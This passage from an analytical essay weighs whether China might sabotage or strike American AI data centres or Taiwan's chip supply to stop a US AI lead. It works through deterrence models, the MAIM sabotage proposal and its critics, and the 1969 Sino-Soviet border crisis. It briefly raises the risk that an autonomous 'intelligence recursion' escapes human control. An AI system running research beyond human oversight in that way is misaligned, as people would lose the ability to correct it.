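An article published by Georgia Tech says a later missile strike, apparently American or Israeli, hit a data centre belonging to Iran's state-run Bank Sepah on 11 March. It adds that Iranian state media claimed Iran had attacked an Oracle data centre in Dubai on 2 April. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Iran's Revolutionary Guards had threatened to hit the Stargate AI data centre in the Emirates if American forces bombed Iran's electricity grid.

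These attacks show that drones can damage a large data centre, but they are weak evidence that an attacker could stop an AI programme. Amazon's buildings served cloud computing customers across the Middle East, while American companies train their leading models mainly in the United States. Iran was already at war, its targets were a short flight away, and it was retaliating rather than trying to slow American AI. It threatened the Stargate AI site to deter attacks on its own power stations.

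The Gulf strikes suggest that a state unwilling to attack the American homeland might look for American AI sites elsewhere. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) argues that where to build these data centers is becoming a strategic decision as well as a commercial one. A large American site in the Gulf would be somewhat like Jinmen, the exposed island that China shelled in the 1950s to pressure Taipei and Washington. The comparison is loose, since Jinmen is just off the Chinese coast and China buys much of its oil from the Gulf states.

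CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* proposes that Washington announce it will treat an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on the United States. Washington would leave the list of companies vague and respond to the first test of the policy with decisive force. Such a policy might protect sites abroad, but it would also commit the United States to escalate over an attack on a building in another country.

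### How well an attack would have to work

The worked example has assumed so far that an attack always freezes the balance of power. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability s. Success is still worth 4 to the declining state. If the attack fails, the state gets half the stake in the first period and a share of 0.2 from then on, and it has still paid for a war:

0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2/(1 − 0.9) − 1 = 1.3

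Waiting is worth at most 1.9, so attacking is better if:

4s + 1.3(1 − s) > 1.9, which means s > 0.6/2.7 ≈ 0.22

This is the same threshold as for r, the probability that the decline is coming at all. The two match because an attack gains the state something only when the decline is real and the attack stops it. A state that is unsure of both should attack only if the product of the two chances is high enough:

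r × s > 0.22

A government that put each probability at 50 per cent would get a product of 25 per cent and attack. If it gave the attack only a 40 per cent chance of working, the product would be 20 per cent and it would wait, even though each probability alone is well above 22 per cent.

Success here means stopping the shift for good, which is a lot to expect of an attack on something that people can rebuild. Suppose the attack only postpones the fall by three periods. The state then claims half the stake for four periods instead of one, and 0.2 afterwards:

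0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) + 0.6561 × 2 − 1 ≈ 2.03

That is barely better than waiting, so the attack would have to be very likely to work. The next table is for a state that is certain the decline is coming.

| How long a successful attack postpones the fall | Value of a successful attack | Chance of success needed to justify attacking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 period | 1.57 | None is high enough |
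| 2 periods | 1.81 | None is high enough |
| 3 periods | 2.03 | 82% |
| 5 periods | 2.41 | 54% |
| 10 periods | 3.06 | 34% |
| For ever | 4.00 | 22% |

The Stuxnet sabotage and the 2025 bombing are each estimated to have delayed Iran's nuclear programme by at most about two years. If each period is a year, that puts them near the top of the table. In this example, an attack on AI that caused a similar delay would not have been worth a war.

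But a short delay could be worth more to China than the table suggests. Its models were recently about seven months behind the best American ones. An attack that delayed American companies by a year could put China in front, if its own companies kept working at full speed. The fall might then never happen. This is probably the best argument for a limited attack, but it holds only if the United States does not respond by damaging Chinese data centres.

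### Taiwan's chip factories

The most effective way to cause a long delay might be to cut off the supply of chips from TSMC's factories in Taiwan. People used to call the island's chip industry a "silicon shield", because a war would also have cut off China's supply. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) argues that American export controls have weakened the shield. If China cannot buy the best chips anyway, it has less to lose from a war that stops production.

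They also saw a possible deadline. TSMC opened a factory in Arizona in late 2024 and has committed more than $100 billion to expand there. But they expected chips made in Arizona to need some finishing work in Taiwan for years, and thought the United States was unlikely to gain much independence from the island before 2030. Each step towards independence reduces what China would gain by cutting the Americans off. If Beijing came to believe that it was falling behind for good, it would have a reason to act while the Americans still depended on Taiwan. The Arizona factories would limit China's time to act, as the approach of winter does in the Himalayas, but the limit would be years rather than weeks.

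Losing TSMC would stop the supply of new chips but leave the United States with those it already had. If American computing power would otherwise double every year, then after two years without new chips the country would have a quarter of what it had planned, but still as much as on the day the supply stopped. A seizure or blockade of Taiwan could therefore slow a gradual American advance considerably. It would do little to prevent the kind of breakthrough that would frighten Beijing most, a sudden one that ran on existing machines.

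Powers-Riggs and Bresnick do not predict a war over chips. They write that politics will remain the most important factor in Beijing's policy towards Taiwan, and that a fragile economy and doubts about the army's readiness are reasons for Xi to wait.

The border-war comparison fits Taiwan best, because the island is disputed territory and Fravel's theory applies to it directly. Ferguson expects China to act there first. But the existing dispute makes the comparison hard to test. If China attacked Taiwan soon after an American breakthrough, outsiders would struggle to tell whether AI had caused the attack or only influenced its timing.

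### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known argument that states would attack a rival's AI project is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the AI company Scale. The argument has six steps:

1. A state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, and might even undermine nuclear deterrence.
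2. Its rivals could not trust a promise that it would not do so.
3. The most plausible route to such dominance is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy. People might also lose control of the result, so a recursion would threaten the state's allies as well as its enemies.
4. Rivals would notice, because their intelligence services already have every reason to spy on AI projects.
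5. They could disable the project by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres.
6. They would therefore threaten to do so, and the threat would deter states from trying to gain sole control.

The first two steps restate the commitment problem. Hendrycks and his co-authors also want governments to make the threat more predictable by agreeing on stages of escalation, discussing which activities are unacceptable and eventually inspecting each other's data centres.

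The sixth step does not follow automatically from the fifth, as the worked example shows. A rising state that is attacked after going ahead with its project gets 4 if the attack works. If the attack fails, it gets 6.7, which is the whole stake of 10 less the 2.3 that goes to its rival and the 1 lost to the war. It could get as much as 6 by abandoning the project. The threat therefore deters it only if the attack has at least a 26 per cent chance of working.

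Below 22 per cent, the rival has no reason to attack. Between 22 and 26 per cent, the rival attacks and the project goes ahead anyway, which is the worst result for both. That range is narrow here, but if the rising state lost 0.5 from the war instead of 1, the range would extend to 44 per cent. A leader that thinks it can withstand an attack is harder to deter, even when its rival is willing to launch one.

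### Critics and replies

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, including Iskander Rehman, made a related objection in an early commentary on MAIM. A state that stops its project loses roughly what it would lose in an attack, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of attack would be useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend money protecting its data centres, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal hostile intentions. The point about money is reasonable, but the one about intentions is weaker, because any sensible company protects its data centres from thieves and spies.

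The critics also object that MAIM lacks a clear trigger. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, notes that in nuclear deterrence everyone knows the trigger for retaliation is a nuclear attack. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat as conditions of deterrence, and finds that MAIM does not yet meet the paper's conditions. Even a clear red line can fail to deter, as Zhou Enlai's warning about the 38th parallel did in 1950.

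Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion is a usable red line, and that vague red lines can work too. American generals, for example, have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not specified how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems eager to test the limit. This is a fair point about deterrence in general, but a blackout is obvious, whereas a company's move from AI-assisted to fully automated research could be gradual and hidden. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude reportedly leads is well short of full autonomy, and it is unclear what share would justify sabotage. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* objects to MAIM on similar grounds.

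Mazarr's later essay argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to disarm the other by striking first, while MAIM requires both sides to remain able to strike first. He fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja had already rejected the nuclear standard before that essay appeared. They say MAIM does not depend on retaliation and compare it to the campaign against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison explains the mechanism well but is hardly reassuring, since neither sabotage nor bombing prevented another war with Iran.

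They also argue that sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it, since a project's leaders would still expect to lose their work. But they want early, limited sabotage to serve as a warning that a rival has gone too far, and an anonymous attack is a poor warning. American engineers might blame a software fault, or officials might blame Russia. China avoided this problem in 1962 and 1979 by fighting openly and publicly explaining why. If it did the same over AI, the United States would know whom to retaliate against.

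The two sides disagree mainly about what causes the dangers. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information could lead to premature attacks, but blame the race to superintelligence rather than their proposal. If Mazarr is right that AI will advance too gradually to give anyone a clear moment to attack, MAIM adds an unnecessary threat of war.

### One estimate of the odds

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts numbers on the argument. He reduces it to three claims about artificial superintelligence (ASI) and gives his confidence in each, assuming the earlier ones hold:

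- China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence (70 per cent).
- China would then take action that delayed American AI by at least six months (60 per cent).
- The United States would back down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent).

Multiplying them gives:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

Delaney describes the result, 25 per cent, as the chance that this dynamic slows American AI by at least six months. But his second claim already includes a delay of that length, so his first two claims together imply a 42 per cent chance of one. The 25 per cent is better read as the chance that China causes such a delay and Washington then gives way. Neither figure is the probability that an attack would work, and the 25 per cent is close to the 22 per cent threshold in the worked example only by coincidence.

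The three claims are also less independent than the multiplication implies. As Delaney notes, China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. Someone who doubts that Washington would back down should therefore lower the second number as well as the third.

His second claim covers everything from cyberattacks to nuclear detonations, and he thinks the more extreme actions are much less likely. States already carry out cyberattacks on each other, but a strike on a nuclear-armed rival's civilian data centres would break with normal practice.

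Delaney also explains how the lack of a red line could help the United States. American companies could add computing power a little at a time, so that no single step seemed to justify an attack. He doubts this would be entirely safe. NATO countries have never specified exactly what would make them shoot down a Russian aircraft, yet he thinks Russia is still more careful than if it expected no response. China could also begin with minor sabotage and become more aggressive, showing Washington China's limits. Washington might still misread the signs, because China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little.

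### Rehearsing an attack and preparing for one

The most prominent recent American discussion of such attacks concerns China's data centres. In August 2026, a CNAS study proposed an exercise on intervening against a Chinese AGI project. This is one of the study's nine recommendations, and none of the others calls for a strike. They include better tracking of the resources that go into AGI, and diplomatic channels with China and American allies. In a passage that TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes, the study calls missile and bomb attacks "the most dangerous" option. It suggests that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation.

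An exercise of this kind would force officials to say what they would hit and how long the damage would last. They would face the same difficulty as planners in Beijing, and in one respect a greater one, because many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight. People around the world already have copies, and bombing the data centres that trained the models would not destroy those copies.

Chinese state media reacted angrily to the study. Global Times' *Military strikes on China’s data centers* called talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". An editorial does not bind the Chinese government, but it would make a Chinese strike on American data centres more awkward to defend. The study could also make Beijing more afraid of an American attack, although it presented the exercise as preparation.

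Governments can also discourage attacks by making them less likely to work. Mazarr recommends that the United States disperse, conceal and protect its AI infrastructure, build spare capacity, and exchange promises with China not to attack each other's programmes. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also argue for resilience, whichever country is ahead. In the worked example, such measures lower s, and the rival has no reason to attack once s falls below 22 per cent.

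Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, want states to avoid protecting AI projects in ways that rivals could see as drastic escalation. Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM might even prefer American companies to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that China could see what they were doing and interfere without missiles. That would be a strange policy for companies that are also trying to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing their models.

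The move from exposed to protected data centres could itself be dangerous. Suppose Beijing thinks there is an even chance that a decisive American lead is coming, and that an attack would have a 50 per cent chance of stopping it this year but only 10 per cent once the Americans have dispersed their computers. The chance that a lead is coming and an attack would stop it is then 25 per cent this year, but only 5 per cent after the dispersal. Beijing might otherwise have spent the year finding out whether the threat was real, but now it would have a reason to attack before it knew. Dispersing the computers before anyone expects a breakthrough would avoid most of this danger.

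## What nuclear weapons change

An attack on data centres in the United States, even a failed one, would be an attack on a country with thousands of nuclear warheads. China has fought nuclear-armed opponents twice, in Korea and on the Soviet border, and did not attack their cities or industry either time.

| Conflict | Did China have nuclear weapons? | Did its opponent? | Where they fought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
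| Korea, 1950–53 | No | Yes, the United States | Korea |
| India, 1962 | No | No | Disputed land in the Himalayas |
| Soviet Union, 1969 | Yes, since 1964, but very few | Yes | Disputed river islands and remote parts of the border |
| Vietnam, 1979 | Yes | No, but its Soviet ally did | Northern Vietnam |

Korea and Vietnam are the only places where China has sent armies deep into land it did not claim. Neither South Korea nor Vietnam had nuclear weapons, but each had an ally that did, so a nuclear-armed ally did not always keep Chinese troops out. This history is more relevant to Taiwan than to the United States itself.

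China attacked American troops in Korea even though it had no atomic bombs and the United States had about 300 by the end of 1950. But both sides accepted limits. American bombers largely stayed out of Manchuria, and China did not attack American bases in Japan. China also had no practical way to strike the United States itself, so the fact that it didn't is little evidence of what it would do now that it can.

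The 1969 crisis is the only one of the four conflicts in which both sides had nuclear weapons. Few other conflicts have involved two nuclear-armed states, and the main ones are the fighting between India and Pakistan in 1999 and 2025.

### The ambush at Zhenbao

Gerson (2010), in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict*, traces China's plan back to January 1968, when a clash on another river island killed four Chinese. China's top military body told border commanders to prepare a counterattack for a politically favourable moment, but Soviet patrols became less frequent before they could carry it out. Beijing revived the plan after a series of clashes the following winter at Zhenbao, which was on China's side of the main channel and much closer to the Chinese bank. Mao approved an operation in which the troops were to strike suddenly, avoid a longer fight and bring back proof, such as captured weapons.

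On the night of 1 March 1969 about 300 Chinese soldiers hid in foxholes on the island. The next morning 20 or 30 Chinese border guards marched towards it across the ice, shouting slogans. A Soviet patrol came to order them off, as usual. The front row of Chinese, who seemed to be unarmed, scattered, and the row behind them opened fire. Soviet reinforcements took nearly two hours to drive the Chinese back.

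After the invasion of Czechoslovakia, Mao apparently hoped that a small, violent shock would deter the Soviet Union by showing that China would fight. Soviet leaders instead saw a neighbour willing to attack a much stronger country, and wondered what it would do next. On 15 March the Soviets probably started another clash, in which they used at least 50 tanks and armoured vehicles and fired about 10,000 artillery rounds. They also put their nuclear missile forces in the Far East on alert for several days. Mao reportedly told his army to stop fighting.

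### From dismissal to alarm

Moscow then offered talks while hinting at nuclear war. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023) describes the threats as an attempt to coerce China into negotiating. On 21 March the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, tried to phone Mao, but the Chinese operator called him a revisionist and refused to connect him. Soviet radio told listeners in Mandarin that Soviet rockets could carry nuclear warheads almost any distance and that China had nothing comparable. Moscow then denied threatening anyone.

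Beijing was not impressed at first. In April Zhou Enlai called the Soviet behaviour "an empty show of strength", and in July four senior marshals still thought a major war unlikely. Three events in August changed this. On the 13th Soviet troops ambushed and killed 38 Chinese soldiers in Xinjiang. On the 18th Boris Davydov, a Soviet diplomat in Washington, asked an American official over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. On the 27th CIA director Richard Helms told reporters that Moscow had been asking foreign Communist governments about such an attack.

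The same day, China set up a group to prepare for air raids and evacuations, and a day later it ordered mobilisation in the border provinces. In September Mao agreed to a meeting between Zhou and Kosygin at Beijing's airport. Zhou told him that China had a small nuclear force and did not want war, but would fight to the end if the Soviets attacked its nuclear sites.

Gerson regards this as a rare case in which nuclear threats forced a government to negotiate. He thinks the Soviet approaches to other governments mattered most, because Beijing could assume that Moscow would not discuss an attack with foreigners unless it was serious. The timing fits this explanation, but he had few Chinese archival documents to confirm it, and the ambush in Xinjiang had already shaken Mao.

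The meeting did not calm Mao or Lin Biao for long. Kosygin had not explicitly ruled out a nuclear strike, and they came to suspect that his visit was cover for one. They expected an attack on 1 October, China's National Day. Lin proposed emptying a reservoir near Beijing in case the Soviets bombed the dam, but Zhou opposed this because the water would have flooded dozens of communities. When no attack came, they took the delay as a sign that it was still coming, and now expected it on the eve of the border talks, which were due to begin on 20 October. Lin most feared 19 October, when the Soviet delegation's plane would enter Chinese airspace.

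Mao and most of the leadership left the capital. On 18 October Lin ordered the army to disperse its heavy weapons and told the missile forces to prepare for launch. He had not asked Mao first, although he insisted that only Mao could approve a launch. His order included a type of missile that was not yet in service. It was the only time, at least up to 2010, that China put its nuclear forces on full alert. If the Soviets had noticed, they might have thought China was about to fire. The Soviet delegation landed safely and the talks opened on schedule.

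### Restraint or recklessness

For a defender of the border-war comparison, the ambush shows that China would take a grave risk against a nuclear superpower even when it could hardly retaliate with nuclear weapons. Fravel lists this dispute among those that risked nuclear war.

Critics can point out that after the ambush, Zhou told a commander that this was a local war and China did not want to expand it. Neither side launched a general offensive, and China agreed to talks once it believed the nuclear threat.

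Both arguments are partly right, but they apply to different months. Gerson finds little sign that nuclear weapons affected the decision to attack in March. China's leaders seem to have planned a single, small operation without expecting a nuclear crisis, so the ambush is better evidence that they misjudged the Soviet reaction than that they knowingly risked nuclear war. By October they were very afraid of nuclear war, and they then evacuated, dispersed their forces and negotiated, but did not attack.

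It is harder to say what restrained Moscow. According to an article from the Hoover Institution, the Soviet leadership was seriously considering a nuclear strike. Gerson finds no available evidence of this and thinks the threats were mainly meant to start negotiations, though he allows that Moscow may have thought more seriously about bombing China's nuclear sites with conventional weapons. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, said that the defence minister wanted to use nuclear weapons without restriction, while a senior officer warned that this would mean world war. If Gerson is right, Moscow was not planning a nuclear strike, so China's small arsenal did not prevent one.

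For AI, the misjudgement in March is more worrying than the fear in October. Chinese leaders would have a strong reason not to order a missile strike on American soil if they understood that it could lead to nuclear war. But they might order sabotage that they considered limited, as Mao considered the ambush limited, and then find that Washington disagreed.

### What an attack on American soil would cost

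A Chinese strike on data centres in Virginia would be a greater escalation than any in the border wars, and China could not end the resulting conflict by pulling back its troops.

The worked example has mostly used a war that costs the attacker 1, which is a tenth of what the whole stake is worth for ever. If the cost is c, an attack that is certain to stop the decline is worth 5 − c to the declining state. Once c reaches 2, the state would gain nothing by fighting later, so its stronger rival could give it nothing from the next period on. Peace is then worth only the 1 that the rival can hand over today. The state attacks if:

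5 − c > 1, which means c < 4

If the harm from war is above 4, the weaker side waits, even though it expects to lose the entire stake. The prospect of that harm keeps the peace in this case, but it doesn't increase the weaker side's share.

Nuclear war would cost far more than 4, but an attack would not make it certain. Suppose that the conventional fighting costs 1, that a nuclear war would cost another 100, and that n is the probability that the attack leads to one. The attack is worthwhile only if:

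1 + 100n < 4, which means n < 3%

If the attack has only an even chance of stopping the decline, the limit falls to 1.65 per cent. The figure of 100 is invented, and no government could reliably tell a 2 per cent risk of nuclear war from a 4 per cent one. But the calculation shows why a risk that sounds small could deter an attack, especially one that might not work.

Recent wars suggest that an attack on a nuclear power is far from certain to bring nuclear retaliation. India hit Pakistani air bases with missiles in May 2025, and in June Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with drones it had smuggled into Russia. Neither Pakistan nor Russia responded with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine was already fighting off an invasion, and India and Pakistan agreed to stop fighting after four days. A Chinese attack on American companies in peacetime would be more of a shock, and the resulting conflict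 might be harder to end quickly.

China's method of attack would matter at least as much as its target. Damaging software in a data centre is less likely to start a nuclear war than firing missiles at the building, and Washington might not be sure who had done it. When both sides fear nuclear war, each may also feel freer to do things that seem too minor to start one, a problem scholars call the stability-instability paradox. Gerson doubts that this explains the ambush at Zhenbao, because China's few bombs do not seem to have made it bolder. The paradox fits cyber sabotage between today's China and the United States much better. Nuclear weapons may therefore make a Chinese missile strike very unlikely but do much less to prevent sabotage.

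### China's arsenal then and now

In 1969 the CIA thought China had fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a handful of bombers. The year before, Mao had told a visitor that China was "in a sense" still a non-nuclear power. Chinese leaders doubted that these weapons would deter Moscow, so they threatened to answer a nuclear attack with a long ground war. China had about 59 divisions near the border and a population of 700 million. Shevchenko recalled that Soviet leaders were terrified of an invasion by millions of Chinese.

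China could not threaten the United States in this way, because an ocean lies between them. To deter an attack on its own territory, China relies much more on missiles that can cross the Pacific.

China now has many more nuclear weapons. In its annual report on China, published in December 2025, the Pentagon estimated that the stockpile remained in the low 600s through 2024 and would exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030. It also estimated that China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into its new silo fields. China also has mobile launchers and ballistic missile submarines. The United States has about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile, but it could not safely use that advantage if even a few Chinese missiles survived an American strike and hit American cities.

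| | 1969, facing the Soviet Union | Mid-2020s, facing the United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China's warheads | Very few | Low 600s |
| How it could deliver them | Medium-range missiles and a few bombers | Intercontinental missiles in silos and on trucks, submarines, bombers |
| Could it count on retaliating after a nuclear attack? | No, and its leaders knew it | Probably |
| Other means of deterrence | The threat of a huge ground war | Conventional missiles, cyberattacks and trade restrictions |

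China's behaviour between 1969 and its recent build-up is evidence against the idea that it attacks when its deterrent is in doubt. In 2006 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that the United States was close to being able to destroy the long-range nuclear forces of China or Russia in a first strike. They estimated that China had only 18 missiles that could reach the American mainland. Chinese strategists noticed the argument, and over the following years China responded with mobile missiles, submarines and eventually the silos. It had time to do so, which it might not have if AI improved very suddenly.

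### If waiting put the deterrent at risk

The case for an early attack is strongest if China believes an American breakthrough would take away its ability to retaliate. In the example so far, the worst outcome for the declining state was losing its share of the stake. A state that could no longer retaliate might also fear a nuclear attack, or demands it could not refuse.

Suppose that, if the state waits, there is a probability m that its rival will use its new strength in the next period to inflict a disaster that also costs 100. Waiting is then worth 1 − 0.9 × 100m. Suppose too that attacking now would certainly prevent this but would carry a probability n of nuclear war, as before. Attacking is better if:

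4 − 100n > 1 − 90m, which means n < 3% + 0.9m

A state that sees no danger in waiting (m = 0) accepts a risk of disaster of up to 3 per cent from attacking. If it thinks waiting carries a 10 per cent chance of disaster, it accepts up to 12 per cent. The decision depends mostly on how the danger of attacking compares with the danger of waiting, and fear of nuclear war can push leaders towards either choice.

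In October 1969 Mao and Lin had no target whose destruction would have removed the Soviet threat. If Chinese leaders came to believe that a few American data centres were about to make China's missiles useless, they might think they could remove that threat by destroying the data centres.

They would also have to believe that the attack would work, and work quickly. If the Americans already had the dangerous system and kept copies elsewhere, a strike on the data centre where they had trained it might provoke the attack China feared.

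### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

James Fearon, whose account of the commitment problem underlies the worked example, considers this fear in Perry World House's 2025 collection, published by RAND. He doubts that even superintelligence would give one nuclear power a safe way to disarm another. He sees two ways a country might try, by destroying its rival's weapons before launch or by intercepting them in flight.

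A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same time. AI could make sense of far more sensor data than human analysts can, though Fearon cites Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who argues that combining all of it may be too hard for any computer. Thousands of pieces of equipment would also have to work on the first attempt, in an operation nobody could rehearse against the real enemy. The defender could add decoys or choose its movements at random, so that no amount of intelligence could predict them.

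Hacking the systems that control the weapons might avoid some of these problems, but Fearon thinks the effect would probably be temporary. The attacker would still have to destroy the other side's weapons or overthrow its government before it recovered. Governments can also disconnect nuclear command systems from outside networks and use randomised codes printed on paper.

He thinks a perfect missile defence is even less likely. A country facing one could use more missiles, more decoys or missiles that change course unpredictably. Even a flawless missile shield would not stop a bomb delivered by sea or smuggled in by lorry. Russia has developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, apparently in part because it is concerned about American missile defences.

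Fearon argues that a richer rival with better weapons cannot safely conquer a nuclear power that can always retaliate. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet its bombs make it very hard to invade. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. In the worked example, this guarantees the declining state a minimum share of the stake once its rival is stronger. If it could count on more than a third of the stake in every later period, waiting would be worth more than 1 + 0.9 × 10/3 = 4, so it would do better to wait even if war reduced its payoff by only 1.

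The auction also suggests that China would be more willing to run risks over Taiwan, which it might well care about more than the United States does, than over US territory such as Virginia. Fearon does not rule out conventional gains for the country that first uses AGI well in war, and he mentions a Chinese attack on Taiwan as a case where better targeting could help.

He argues persuasively that a disarming strike would be difficult. But his argument applies to states whose nuclear forces are well protected, and outsiders cannot be sure how well China's would survive. China's missile submarines, for example, are noisier than American ones and may be easier to find. Some defences he suggests would also take years to build, while a software breakthrough might take months.

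The other difficulty is that uncertainty affects the two sides differently. An American president could not know that a disarming strike would work, which is a good reason not to try one. But the same uncertainty might lead Chinese leaders to put missiles on higher alert or prepare to launch them as soon as sensors detected an attack. Fearon accepts that such countermeasures could be dangerous. He thinks a calculated first strike is less likely than one in a crisis, when each side fears that the other is about to shoot.

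In another paper in the Perry World House collection, Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent. Karl Mueller of RAND, in a separate paper in the collection, argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than the real pace of progress. He adds that China may not want to attack at all, because it could let the Americans take the lead, steal or copy what they learned, and try to put it to use faster. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

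### Borrowing from the Cold War

Mueller sorts the ways of preventing attacks on AI projects into three groups: making an attack less likely to succeed, threatening to punish it, and giving the rival reasons to be content without attacking. Nuclear weapons are most useful for threatening punishment, but only against attacks large enough to make nuclear retaliation believable. Nobody would believe an American threat to answer a corrupted training run with a nuclear strike. Protecting the projects works against smaller attacks too, but the defender has to pay for it in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever remains exposed.

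Frelinger and Mueller develop the protective approach in their 2026 proposal for an "AGI Rideout" strategy. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. During the Cold War, submarines and hardened silos gave both superpowers some confidence that they could do this, so neither had to fire first in a crisis for fear of losing its weapons. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to seek a similar position in AI, with companies and infrastructure that can withstand attacks and armed forces that can counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons even if those weapons appear quickly.

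The strategy's advantage is that the United States would not have to know who would reach AGI first, or when. The strategy is not offered as a way to win the race or slow it down. A government confident of surviving a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack before one happens.

The proposal deals with American security, however, while the border-war comparison is about Chinese fear. Spreading out American data centres would make a Chinese attack less likely to work, but it would not reassure Beijing about its own missiles. New American defences against AI-enabled weapons might even alarm Beijing if they looked capable of stopping Chinese retaliation. China would need its own rideout strategy, and its mobile missiles and submarines already provide part of one. Mazarr proposes adding mutual restraint and assurance to resilience, which comes closer to addressing both governments' fears.

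The Cold War offers a precedent for that as well, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. It strictly limited American and Soviet missile defences, which left each country open to the other's retaliation. The nearest equivalent for AI might be a promise not to use it against the other side's nuclear forces or the systems that control them. That promise would be harder to verify, because a program for tracking submarines or breaking into a command network could sit unnoticed on an ordinary server, whereas satellites could photograph the large radars and launchers that the 1972 treaty restricted.
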